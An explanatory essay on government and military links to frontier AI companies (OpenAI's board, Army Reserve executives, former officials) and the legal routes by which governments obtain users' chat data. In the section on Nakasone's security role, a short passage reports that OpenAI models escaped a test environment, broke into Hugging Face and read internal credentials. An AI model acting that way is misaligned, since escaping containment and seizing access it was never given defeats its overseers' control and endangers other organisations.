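# Government and Military Ties to Frontier AI Companies and the Risk to Users' Data

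## How governments gain influence over AI companies and access to their users' data

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the best-known Chinese one is DeepSeek. Between them, the American companies have hired former intelligence and defence officials, appointed some to their boards, and signed contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Executives from these companies have also joined the Army Reserve. More than a billion people use the companies' chatbots, often to discuss things they would hesitate to tell a friend, and the companies keep records of those conversations.

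A government can influence an AI company's decisions without seeing any user's conversations, and it can obtain users' conversations from a company with which it has no other dealings. Public debate tends to confuse influence with access, for example by treating a retired general's seat on the board as proof that the government reads users' chats, which the appointment alone does not show.

### People, money, pressure and compulsion

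A former official may join a company as a director, an adviser or an employee. Directors vote on the largest decisions, including who runs the company, while advisers and employees bring contacts and a sense of what their former agency wants. None of these positions gives the agency a right to users' data. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that US law bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing them to anyone, with listed exceptions. Those exceptions do not allow a company to give communications to an agency because one of its directors used to work there.

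When a government agency contracts with an AI company, it gets the use of a model and some say over the terms. Whether it gains more influence than that depends on how much the company relies on the income. Anthropic relies little on this income. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters story on the company's prospectus for a stock-market listing, put government contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue. A contract to supply a model also doesn't give the agency access to the company's chat records, meaning the prompts, uploaded files and replies it stores, along with the account details attached to them.

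Governments can put pressure on companies that will not do as they wish. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from defence systems. In June the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic, as Mint also reported, switched the models off for every customer to ensure it complied, and restored them after Commerce relented. Later that month OpenAI limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026).

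Lawyers disagree about how far this can go. A June executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of new models. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required the review without a statute authorizing it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law is a strained fit for AI models, partly because the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the control list. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Both sides may be right, since a company may comply with a legally doubtful demand rather than fight it in court, as Anthropic's shutdown in June suggests. However, blacklisting and export controls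 restrict what a company may sell and to whom, and do not oblige it to hand over users' chats.

Legal compulsion, by contrast, can give a government access to users' data without influence over the company. A warrant can produce a suspect's chats, for example, without changing the company's plans for its models. But it reaches only data the company has kept. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn describes what happened with geofence warrants, which require a company to identify the phones that were near a given place at a given time. They grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. A government can sometimes also compel disclosure in secret and without a court order for each target, notably under Section 702, which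 lets the US collect foreigners' communications from American providers.

### Influence, use and access

What a government gains through these channels matters more than which channel it uses. A government may influence a company's decisions, use the company's models on data the government already holds, or obtain data about the company's users. Any of these can happen without the other two.

Suppose a company called Heron runs a popular chatbot. The defence minister calls Heron's chief executive and asks her to delay the release of a new model by a month, and she agrees. The government has influenced a decision, but it has not used the model, and no user's chats have left Heron's servers.

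Suppose the minister never called. Instead, the ministry bought a licence, installed Heron's model on its own computers and used it to sort ten years of aircraft maintenance reports. Heron did not change its plans, and the ministry read only its own records.

A government can also get a user's data from a company with no officials on its board and no defence contract. Suppose there was no call or licence, and a small-town detective obtained a warrant for one suspect's Heron account. The company's lawyers would check the warrant and send the chats.

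The three can also occur together, and one might make another easier. For example, a company that depends on a ministry's goodwill may not fight that ministry's warrants as hard. Any claim that this has happened at a particular company needs its own evidence.

A government's use of a model is not always as innocent as the maintenance reports suggest. Data that a government already holds can include a great deal about private citizens, some of it bought. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of agencies that pay data brokers for access to location data. A model that analyzes such data could help a government watch people who have never used a chatbot. A company can therefore truthfully say that the government has no access to its users' data even while the government is using its model for surveillance.

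### What a chatbot company stores

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) indicates what user data a government could seek from the company. OpenAI collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, login credentials, payment information and transaction history. It also collects prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from other services the user has connected. The user's browser or device automatically sends its IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), the date and time of each request, and details of the device. OpenAI estimates a rough location from the IP address, and users can choose to share a precise one. Users who connect an address book also upload the details of people who may never have used the service. Separate agreements cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers.

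American law divides such records into content, meaning what was said, and non-content data, which describe the account and its use. Anthropic counts both the user's prompts and the model's responses as content in its report on government requests for the second half of 2025. Non-content data include names, email addresses, login times and IP addresses. OpenAI also lists payment information and transaction history in its report for the same months. Content has stronger protection because it is more revealing. But non-content data can link an anonymous conversation to a person's name and bank card, and an investigator who already has the conversation may want nothing else.

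How long a company keeps user data depends on its retention rules, and deleting a chat does less than users tend to assume. OpenAI commits to removing deleted and "temporary" chats from its systems within 30 days, but it keeps data longer where security, safety or the law requires. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a federal court ordered the company to preserve its output logs, including deleted and temporary chats. Eduardo Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, note that the court later narrowed the order, but that the data OpenAI had already preserved remained subject to legal demands.

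OpenAI has also published two different accounts of when it gives data to governments. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to answering them only on valid legal process, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Its more permissive privacy policy says it may share personal data with authorities, in compliance with the law, if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. The two are compatible because the privacy policy also covers disclosures that OpenAI makes without a request, but a user who read only the policy on government requests would not learn about these.

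### Subpoenas, warrants and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, but not by private companies. The government conducts a search when it intrudes on a person's expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and it ordinarily needs a warrant, which is a judge's advance permission. To get one, investigators must show probable cause, roughly a solid factual reason to expect evidence of a crime, and must describe specifically what they want to search. A subpoena, by contrast, is a written demand for records that an agency, a grand jury or a prosecutor can usually issue without first getting a judge's approval.

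The third-party doctrine can weaken constitutional protection for data that a company holds. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records about him, reasoning that anyone who gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) observes that the doctrine, if applied strictly today, would leave a vast amount of digital information without constitutional protection.

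Congress filled part of the gap in 1986 with the Stored Communications Act. The Act forbids providers to volunteer the contents of their users' communications (though the Justice Department maintains that they may share aggregate, de-identified non-content data) and then sets out what the government needs in order to compel disclosure. The rules stand in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*:

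| Legal tool | What the government must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually only relevance to an inquiry | Name, address, session times, length of service, network address, means of payment |
| Court order | Specific facts that make the records likely to be relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other non-content records |
| Warrant | Probable cause | Content, and everything above |

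The table omits that the Act's text still lets the government demand some content, including messages more than 180 days old, with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer first. A federal appeals court found this unconstitutional for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for content since. OpenAI's policy requires one. xAI's is vaguer, as Pfefferkorn points out, asking for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The government can also require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while it seeks the legal process needed to see them. Most lawyers read the Act as covering chatbots, though its definitions date from 1986 and leave room for disagreement.

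The Supreme Court has also narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a long record of a phone's movements because people don't really "share" this data by carrying a phone. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant to find phones within 150 metres of the building, and Google's Location History led them to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data, and that a couple of hours of data was too little to matter. The Court rejected both arguments. It compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

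Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, reduce the decision to two questions: whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the user shared them so that the company could see or use them. AI chats are clearly highly sensitive. The second question is harder, because a person who types a prompt does want the company's model to process it, and a prosecutor could use that to argue against protection. Suarez and Mieczkowski therefore warn against relying only on *Chatrie*, which is a case about location, and treat *Warshak* as the closer authority, because a user composes a prompt and entrusts it to a provider, as with an email.

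Not all courts have moved in this direction. William Fallon, a litigator, cites a 2025 ruling in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, and a prompt can closely resemble a search. A product's design might matter too. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) reports that speakers at a 2026 privacy conference thought a court might see less privacy in a chat that passes through outside plug-ins or several AI agents, because more parties can access the data. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal decision on whether users have a constitutional privacy interest in their chat histories. After *Chatrie*, the case for protection looks stronger than the case against it, but protection is not yet an established rule.

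### Links, effects and suspicions

A documented link is a connection that a public record establishes, such as an appointment, a contract or a court order. A documented effect is something shown to have happened because of that link. OpenAI's restricted release in June 2026 qualifies, since the company said it had acted at the government's request. The request affected a release decision, and there is no sign that user data changed hands. A suspected effect is one that the link makes plausible but nobody has shown. For example, if a former intelligence chief joins a company's board and the company later softens its policy on military work, the appointment is a documented link, but its effect on the policy is only suspected until a document or a witness connects the two.

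Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether suspicions about government influence are justified, so they should not be dismissed too quickly. Company boards deliberate in private, and courts can forbid a company to tell a user about a demand for their data. Even published figures can reveal little. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national security demands, targeting between 0 and 99 accounts.

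## A former NSA director on OpenAI's board

General Paul Nakasone retired in February 2024 as director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications. He had also led US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations on computer networks. OpenAI appointed him to its board in June 2024.

### Why OpenAI appointed him

OpenAI (2024) explained the appointment as a matter of computer security, saying it had to protect the supercomputers it trains models on, the models' weights and "the data entrusted to us by customers". It also wanted Nakasone's help in using AI to detect cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks. In a short biography, OpenAI described his work at the NSA as safeguarding the country's digital infrastructure and improving its cyberdefences. The biography did not mention the interception of communications,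 which the agency is best known for and which worries OpenAI's critics.

OpenAI also wanted to convince sceptics that it was doing enough to make its models safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). In November 2023 its board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision* (Roytburg, 2024) recounts that the company had since disbanded a safety team after several of the team's leaders quit.

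Nakasone immediately joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up about two weeks earlier, in late May. Altman was a member, and OpenAI planned to consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former NSA official who was already advising the company (OpenAI, 2024). In September the board made the committee independent of management. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Nakasone stayed on, alongside Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

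According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major new models. The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. Members also receive regular reports on models already in use. The briefings and reports are about models, and none of this work requires the committee to see what a particular user typed.

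### His role since the 2025 restructuring

Since OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Nakasone among the Foundation's independent directors. Every Foundation director at the time except Kolter also joined the Group's board, so Nakasone helps govern both organizations.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, several of which concern Nakasone's committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors who decide questions of safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The committee has an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security, and it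 can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Fortune (2025) reported that Nakasone stayed on the committee after the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring, still listed him on both boards in September 2026, when the Group's board had nine voting members. The committee's newest member, Paul Christiano, is an AI safety researcher who also advises the US government. He has no vote on the Group's board, which fits a condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, stay off the Group's board.

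Little is public about what Nakasone has done in these posts. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models and had held up others by asking for more data. OpenAI has not published how Nakasone argued or voted.

Nakasone's best-documented work for OpenAI took place outside the boardroom. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would supply a cybersecurity model to the Japanese government and some companies, according to Kyodo's *OpenAI to provide Japan gov't with advanced cybersecurity AI model*. Nakasone told a press briefing that he had discussed AI-driven cyberattacks with Japanese officials and that they were very interested. He was acting more like an envoy than a director overseeing management. The influence in this case ran from the company to a government, helped by his standing as a former official,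 and Kyodo reported nothing to suggest that user data was involved.

### What a director can and cannot do

A board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and large transactions, and oversees management. It acts by vote, so Nakasone, who has one of the nine votes at OpenAI Group, has no authority to give orders on his own. The work is part-time. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) noted that he was already leading an institute of national defence when he joined.

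Part-time directors depend heavily on what managers choose to tell them, but they can also request information. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's directors, lets a director inspect a company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. Nakasone could properly ask how many government demands for chat records OpenAI receives, how many it contests and how long it keeps deleted chats, but he would struggle to give a proper purpose for reading one user's conversations.

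Directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, which OpenAI's agreement with California restates. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organization's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's, including a former employer's, and to keep its secrets. Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

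Suppose an old colleague at an intelligence agency asked a director for one user's chats. Board members do not normally have access to customer records, so the director would have to persuade an employee who did. That employee would have no warrant or order to rely on, and the search would probably leave a trace in the company's logs. If the chats reached the agency, the director would have broken the duty of loyalty, and the company would probably have broken the Stored Communications Act. This is possible, since insiders do sometimes break rules, but it would take more than one person, and nobody has produced evidence that it has happened at OpenAI.

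Conflict-of-interest rules are less reassuring, because they are mostly about money. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, such as running a company that buys its models. Nakasone was not one of the six. He is among the more independent directors by the usual test, but people who worry about him are concerned that he may still see things as the NSA does, not that his investments will influence him.

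### Snowden's charge

Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance in 2013, responded to the appointment the next day by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products, Roytburg reported. He wrote that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board and called the decision a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth."

He did not name the reason. The most natural way to fill in the argument is this:

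1. A company puts a former NSA director on its board only in order to work more closely with the NSA.
2. The NSA wants private communications from all over the world, and OpenAI holds a great many of them.
3. If OpenAI works more closely with the NSA, the agency will get more of its users' data than it otherwise would.
4. Users have a right that the agency should not get their data in this way.
5. OpenAI understood all this when it made the appointment.

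If all five claims are true, OpenAI knowingly betrayed its users. The claim that the NSA seeks out data is the best supported, and some of the evidence comes from Nakasone's own time as director. In January 2024, *Wyden Releases Documents Confirming the NSA Buys Americans' Internet Browsing Records* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024) made public a letter that Nakasone had signed the month before. In it he confirmed that the agency bought internet records from commercial brokers. *National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows* (Siddiqui, 2024) reported that it did so without a warrant. Fox News quoted Nakasone as acknowledging that the data might concern devices used inside the United States "in certain cases". Wyden pointed out that such records can identify people who have sought help from a suicide hotline. The NSA replied that the records were valuable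 for national security.

Nakasone and Snowden plainly disagree about whether the agency's methods violate anyone's rights. Nakasone campaigned for Congress to renew Section 702. In January 2023 he gave a speech to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews surveillance programmes, which the NSA published as *Keynote Speech by GEN Paul M. Nakasone* (2023). He called the power "irreplaceable" and credited it with saving lives. In 2009, for example, the NSA found that an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan was in contact with an unknown person in the United States. The FBI identified that person as Najibullah Zazi, who was planning with others to set off explosives on the New York subway.

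Nakasone also said in the speech that the law protected privacy. He said the agency could not target Americans anywhere, or anyone inside the United States, and that a court reviewed the programme every year. That December, with the power about to expire, he called it "the most important authority that we utilize day in, day out" and rejected complaints that it amounted to a warrantless dragnet, according to C4ISRNET's *Cyber Command's Nakasone urges renewal of foreign spy law*.

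His letter to Wyden, which followed within days, weakens the reassurance. The safeguards he had praised apply to what the NSA collects under Section 702, not to what it buys. A person could accept everything he said about Section 702 and still object to the agency buying records about Americans that it would otherwise need a court's permission to get. But the NSA bought the records from data brokers, so the purchases are evidence of what it wanted under Nakasone and what he was prepared to defend, not of what, if anything, OpenAI has given it.

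### The security case for the appointment

Snowden's claim that there could be only one reason for the appointment is the easiest to answer, because OpenAI also had good reason to want help protecting its models from theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying OpenAI or being monitored by it. For a rival state, stealing weights could be far cheaper than training a comparable model. The Associated Press (2024) reported that OpenAI expected Nakasone to help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", and few people have more experience with state hackers. In his 2023 speech, he described how US intelligence agencies had used Section 702 to discover that a foreign adversary had acquired sensitive information about the US military through a cyberattack.

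A foreign intelligence service that broke into OpenAI's servers could read users' chats without a warrant or review by the company's lawyers. If Nakasone has made such a break-in harder, he has helped protect users' privacy, even if Snowden is right about the NSA.

It is difficult to tell whether he has strengthened OpenAI's security. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that the models also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, and that about a week passed before OpenAI realized its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. That is a poor result for a company that had appointed a director to improve its security two years earlier. However, a part-time director does not run security operations,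 and there is no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff to help oversee them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier, similar failures.

The security case explains why OpenAI might have wanted Nakasone, but it doesn't show how much good he has done or rule out other motives. OpenAI already had a head of security and Joyce's advice. Part of what a retired four-star general adds is standing with governments and with customers who worry about security. His meetings in Japan suggest that OpenAI values that standing. I suspect its motives were mixed, which would contradict the claim that it had only one.

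### Why an agency needs no friend on the board

Closer relations with the NSA would bring it very little additional data. JURIST's *US NSA director urges Congress to renew foreign surveillance provisions* (2023) explained that under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can issue directives that compel American providers to hand over communications. A company must comply with a valid directive whatever its directors think of the NSA. Where no law requires or permits the disclosure, a friendly director cannot lawfully arrange it.

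This reply works well against the idea that Nakasone is a secret channel for chats. It works less well against the concern that a director could influence the decisions the law leaves to the company, which would not require access to chat records. OpenAI decides how long to keep most chats, and therefore how much data there is to demand. It can challenge a demand that looks too broad, or comply and save the legal fees. It also has some room to volunteer information. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose communications when it must do so to protect its own rights or property, and OpenAI's privacy policy, as described earlier, reserves wide discretion to share data about people who break its terms.

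### The weaker claim

A more careful critic could therefore argue, without alleging betrayal, that Nakasone makes OpenAI somewhat more accommodating towards intelligence agencies. Nakasone might have this effect because he shares the agencies' outlook, talks to them informally, or sees less reason to fight their demands.

His views are on the public record. Someone who believes that Section 702 already protects privacy well will probably regard a demand made under it as legitimate, and a court challenge as a waste of money. None of the other directors has run an intelligence agency, so they may defer to him on such questions. But his experience could also help users, because he knows what the rules allow and might recognize an improper demand that a board of executives and academics would approve without question.

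A former NSA director is likely to stay in informal contact with old colleagues, and much of that contact would be harmless or useful. OpenAI would want to hear from the NSA if Chinese or Russian hackers were preparing to attack it. The risk is that a conversation about attackers moves on to suspicious accounts, and that OpenAI then volunteers details about them that the NSA would otherwise have had to demand. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

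If OpenAI became less willing to contest government demands, that would matter most to users and be the hardest change to detect. Company lawyers probably handle individual demands without consulting the board, so Nakasone's influence would come through general policy. His role in that policy is unclear. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly defined the "safety and security" decisions his committee oversees. Outsiders do not know whether these include the handling of government demands, or whether the committee reviewed the contract OpenAI signed with the Department of Defense in February 2026.

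OpenAI's cooperation with the government since he joined the board does not show that he influenced the company, because companies also comply with governments for reasons unrelated to who sits on their boards. OpenAI limited a release at the government's request in June 2026, but Anthropic switched off two models that same month to comply with export controls, even though it was in open dispute with the Department of Defense.

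Internal company records would be better evidence. Minutes or emails in which Nakasone argued against challenging a demand, or for keeping chats longer, would confirm the weaker claim, especially if the company then followed his advice. So would messages in which he and a serving official discussed particular users. Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about the committee's work, so such evidence can become public. Figures on how often OpenAI contested demands before and after June 2024 would also help, though ChatGPT's growth and changes in the kinds of demand would complicate the comparison.

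Evidence against the claim could include court records showing that OpenAI fought a secret order with the board's support, or internal records showing that Nakasone had no part in decisions about government demands. An independent audit could check who had opened users' chats and what data had left the company, but it would provide little evidence about his influence on policy.

OpenAI could also reduce the suspicion. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said he would recuse himself in his government job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Nakasone's position is different because he no longer works for the government. But OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and outsiders cannot tell whether he leaves the room when the board discusses the NSA.

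## Technology executives in the Army Reserve and defence officials inside AI companies

Nakasone had retired from the military before OpenAI appointed him. Since then, several technology executives have become military officers while keeping their company jobs, and more former officials have gone to work for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, although none of them had served in the military. Andrew Bosworth was chief technology officer of Meta, and Shyam Sankar held the same post at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024, was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up.

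The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) described the members as part-time senior advisers who would work on targeted projects. According to Baker's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (2026), they must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, and can work remotely. They skip the boot camp that even military doctors and chaplains attend, and they start at a rank that most officers need more than a decade to reach.

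The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited the first four executives with influencing the Army's analysis of munitions supply chains, its investment in its own factories and its plans for drones. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that they had also helped place software developers in operational units. The Army has given little further detail, so outsiders cannot tell how much the executives' advice changed. None of the work described involves chatbot users' records.

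Three more executives joined in June 2026: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites; Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. By then the Army described Weil as a former chief product officer of OpenAI, though he may have had another job there. The unit's link to OpenAI is therefore weaker than in 2025, when one of the company's top executives was a member.

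The Army has meanwhile extended the idea to less senior people, commissioning lieutenants and captains from among technologists with a few years' experience, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) reported in November that the Navy wants to recruit experts in a similar way through a new innovation unit.

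### What the recusal rules cover

The Army seems to have given conflicting accounts of whether the executives must recuse themselves (step aside from decisions in which they have an interest). The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* refers to June 2025 reporting that the first members would not have to recuse themselves from all business with the Department of Defense. A year later, an Army spokesman told DefenseScoop that members had to recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests.

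Each executive has two jobs, one as an Army Reserve officer and one at a technology company. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars government employees from taking a substantial part in a particular matter that affects their own finances or those of an outside employer. This limits what Sankar may do as an officer, but it does not stop him from running a company that sells to the Army.

Separate rules limit when government employees may represent an outside employer to the government, and they are looser for people who serve only briefly. The Office of Government Ethics' *2025 Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* explains that reserve officers on active duty solely for training count as "special government employees", a category for people who serve no more than 130 days a year. Those who have served 60 days or fewer in the past year may generally represent their company to their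 own agency, except on matters they worked on as officials. A member of Detachment 201 who serves the minimum fourteen days is well below the 60-day limit.

An executive could spend a week in uniform advising a general on how to recruit programmers, then try to sell him software the next week as a civilian. This would break no recusal rule as long as she had not worked on that purchase as an officer, but the general might find it harder to turn her away.

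The Army has added safeguards of its own. Members must disclose their finances and take annual ethics training, and they may not help select vendors. A lawyer reviews each task. But the financial disclosures are confidential, so the public has to trust the Army to spot conflicts and enforce the rules.

Strict enforcement also undermines the reason for recruiting these people. Miller gave Sankar as an example of the Army's tight limits: in uniform, he may not deal with AI programmes, and he has helped manage talent instead. That is reassuring about Palantir's contracts, but it prevents the Army from using the AI expertise of a leading builder of AI software. Relaxing the limits would let the Army use more of its officers' expertise, but it would also make the conflict of interest more serious.

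Even strict recusal leaves two gaps. Section 208 covers particular matters, such as a contract or a rule aimed at one industry, but generally not broad policy, so an officer who persuaded the Army to buy more commercial technology of every kind might help his own company without discussing it. Recusal also cannot stop an officer from learning useful information, such as what the Army expects to need in three years. He will probably remember it when he returns to his company, though the law forbids him to exploit confidential information.

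Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, raised this second danger in July 2025, when it asked the department's Inspector General to investigate the appointments. Its letter, quoted by MeriTalk, compared them to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". The sums involved make the worry understandable. The Next Web put Sankar's reported stock and options at more than $200 million and one of Palantir's Army contracts at $823 million, while a part-time lieutenant colonel earns roughly $10,000 a year. The Next Web's article, published a year after the letter, mentioned the request for an investigation but reported no result.

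The critics' case concerns contracts, which are a separate issue from the risk to users' data. An executive such as a chief product officer could harm users more than a part-time director could, because executives help decide what a product records and may have access to the records. But the Stored Communications Act has no exception that would let a reserve officer hand over a user's chats because a general ordered it, and there is no public evidence that anyone has given such an order.

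### Driscoll and Larson at OpenAI

Dan Driscoll, then Secretary of the Army, swore in the second group of executives in June 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll joins OpenAI* (2026), the White House confirmed his resignation on 31 August, and OpenAI announced his appointment on 2 November.

Former army secretary Dan Driscoll is OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization, a new post. OpenAI wants him to advise its leaders, work with American allies on using AI responsibly, and help its staff understand what national security institutions need. *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*, by Vipers, describes the appointment as part of a push to win government contracts and shape policy on military AI. The job gives him no vote on OpenAI's board.

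Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that he saw a trend of hiring important officials to strengthen OpenAI's dealings with government. Driscoll may be less useful for that than his old title suggests, because he resigned after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department OpenAI would most like to sell to. He has other connections, since he went to law school with Vice President JD Vance and took part in talks on ending the war in Ukraine.

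Rogelberg noted that while in office, Driscoll had pushed for the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a policy that helps OpenAI along with many other companies. He may have thought it was good policy, and there is no evidence that he favoured OpenAI. But section 208 also requires officials to step aside from matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job. The public does not know when Driscoll and OpenAI began talking. The rule would have applied only if they began before he resigned, and whether he complied would then depend on what he was working on at the time.

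Joseph Larson has a more direct role in OpenAI's government business. At the Department of Defense, he oversaw Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects in military imagery. He was later a senior vice president at Anduril, a weapons company, and then joined OpenAI. ExecutiveBiz listed him as OpenAI's vice president and head of government in July 2026, when he joined the board of Arkenstone Defense, which helps commercial companies meet the requirements for selling to the US government.

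Larson was also a colonel in the Marine Corps Reserve and an intelligence officer with a programme that trains military staffs. Like the first members of Detachment 201, he held a company job and a military post at the same time, but his company job was managing relations with the government. There is no public evidence that he used his reserve post to help OpenAI or passed users' data to anyone. Still, he is better placed than Driscoll to affect what OpenAI sells to the government, because he runs that work and Driscoll only advises on it.

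### What cooling-off periods allow

Section 207 of the criminal code restricts what former officials may do for a new employer. If they took a substantial part in a contract or another matter involving specific parties while in government, they may never try to influence the government about it on someone else's behalf. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government. For a year after leaving, senior officials also may not contact their old department to seek official action for anyone else. A law passed in 2017 bars the most senior officers and civilians who leave the Department of Defense from lobbying it for up to two years.

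A separate, stricter procurement rule bars officials from accepting compensation from a contractor for a year if they managed or made key decisions on one of its contracts worth more than $10 million. The rule covers only specified roles and decisions, so it would usually not apply to a political leader who promoted a general policy of buying commercial technology.

Driscoll therefore cannot lobby the Army for OpenAI until at least September 2027. The 2017 law restricts some behind-the-scenes preparation for lobbying but allows general advice on strategy, so from his first day he could tell OpenAI's staff how the Army chooses what to buy and which arguments its generals find convincing. The cooling-off rules also do not stop him from promoting OpenAI's models to allied governments, which is the stated focus of his job.

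The time limits run from the day an official leaves government, no matter who hires him next. An official who spends two years at a weapons company can then join an AI company and lobby for it, restricted only by the permanent ban on matters he handled himself.

### Anthropic's trustees and advisers

Richard Fontaine, a former National Security Council and State Department official, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2025. According to Anthropic, the trust selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense.

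Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service. Fontaine was still a trustee in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, was joining him. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The trust can elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorized seats, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. Its control was weaker in practice in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one empty seat that the trust could fill. The chief executive breaks ties. Fontaine can help change who sits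 on the board, but he has no vote on its decisions.

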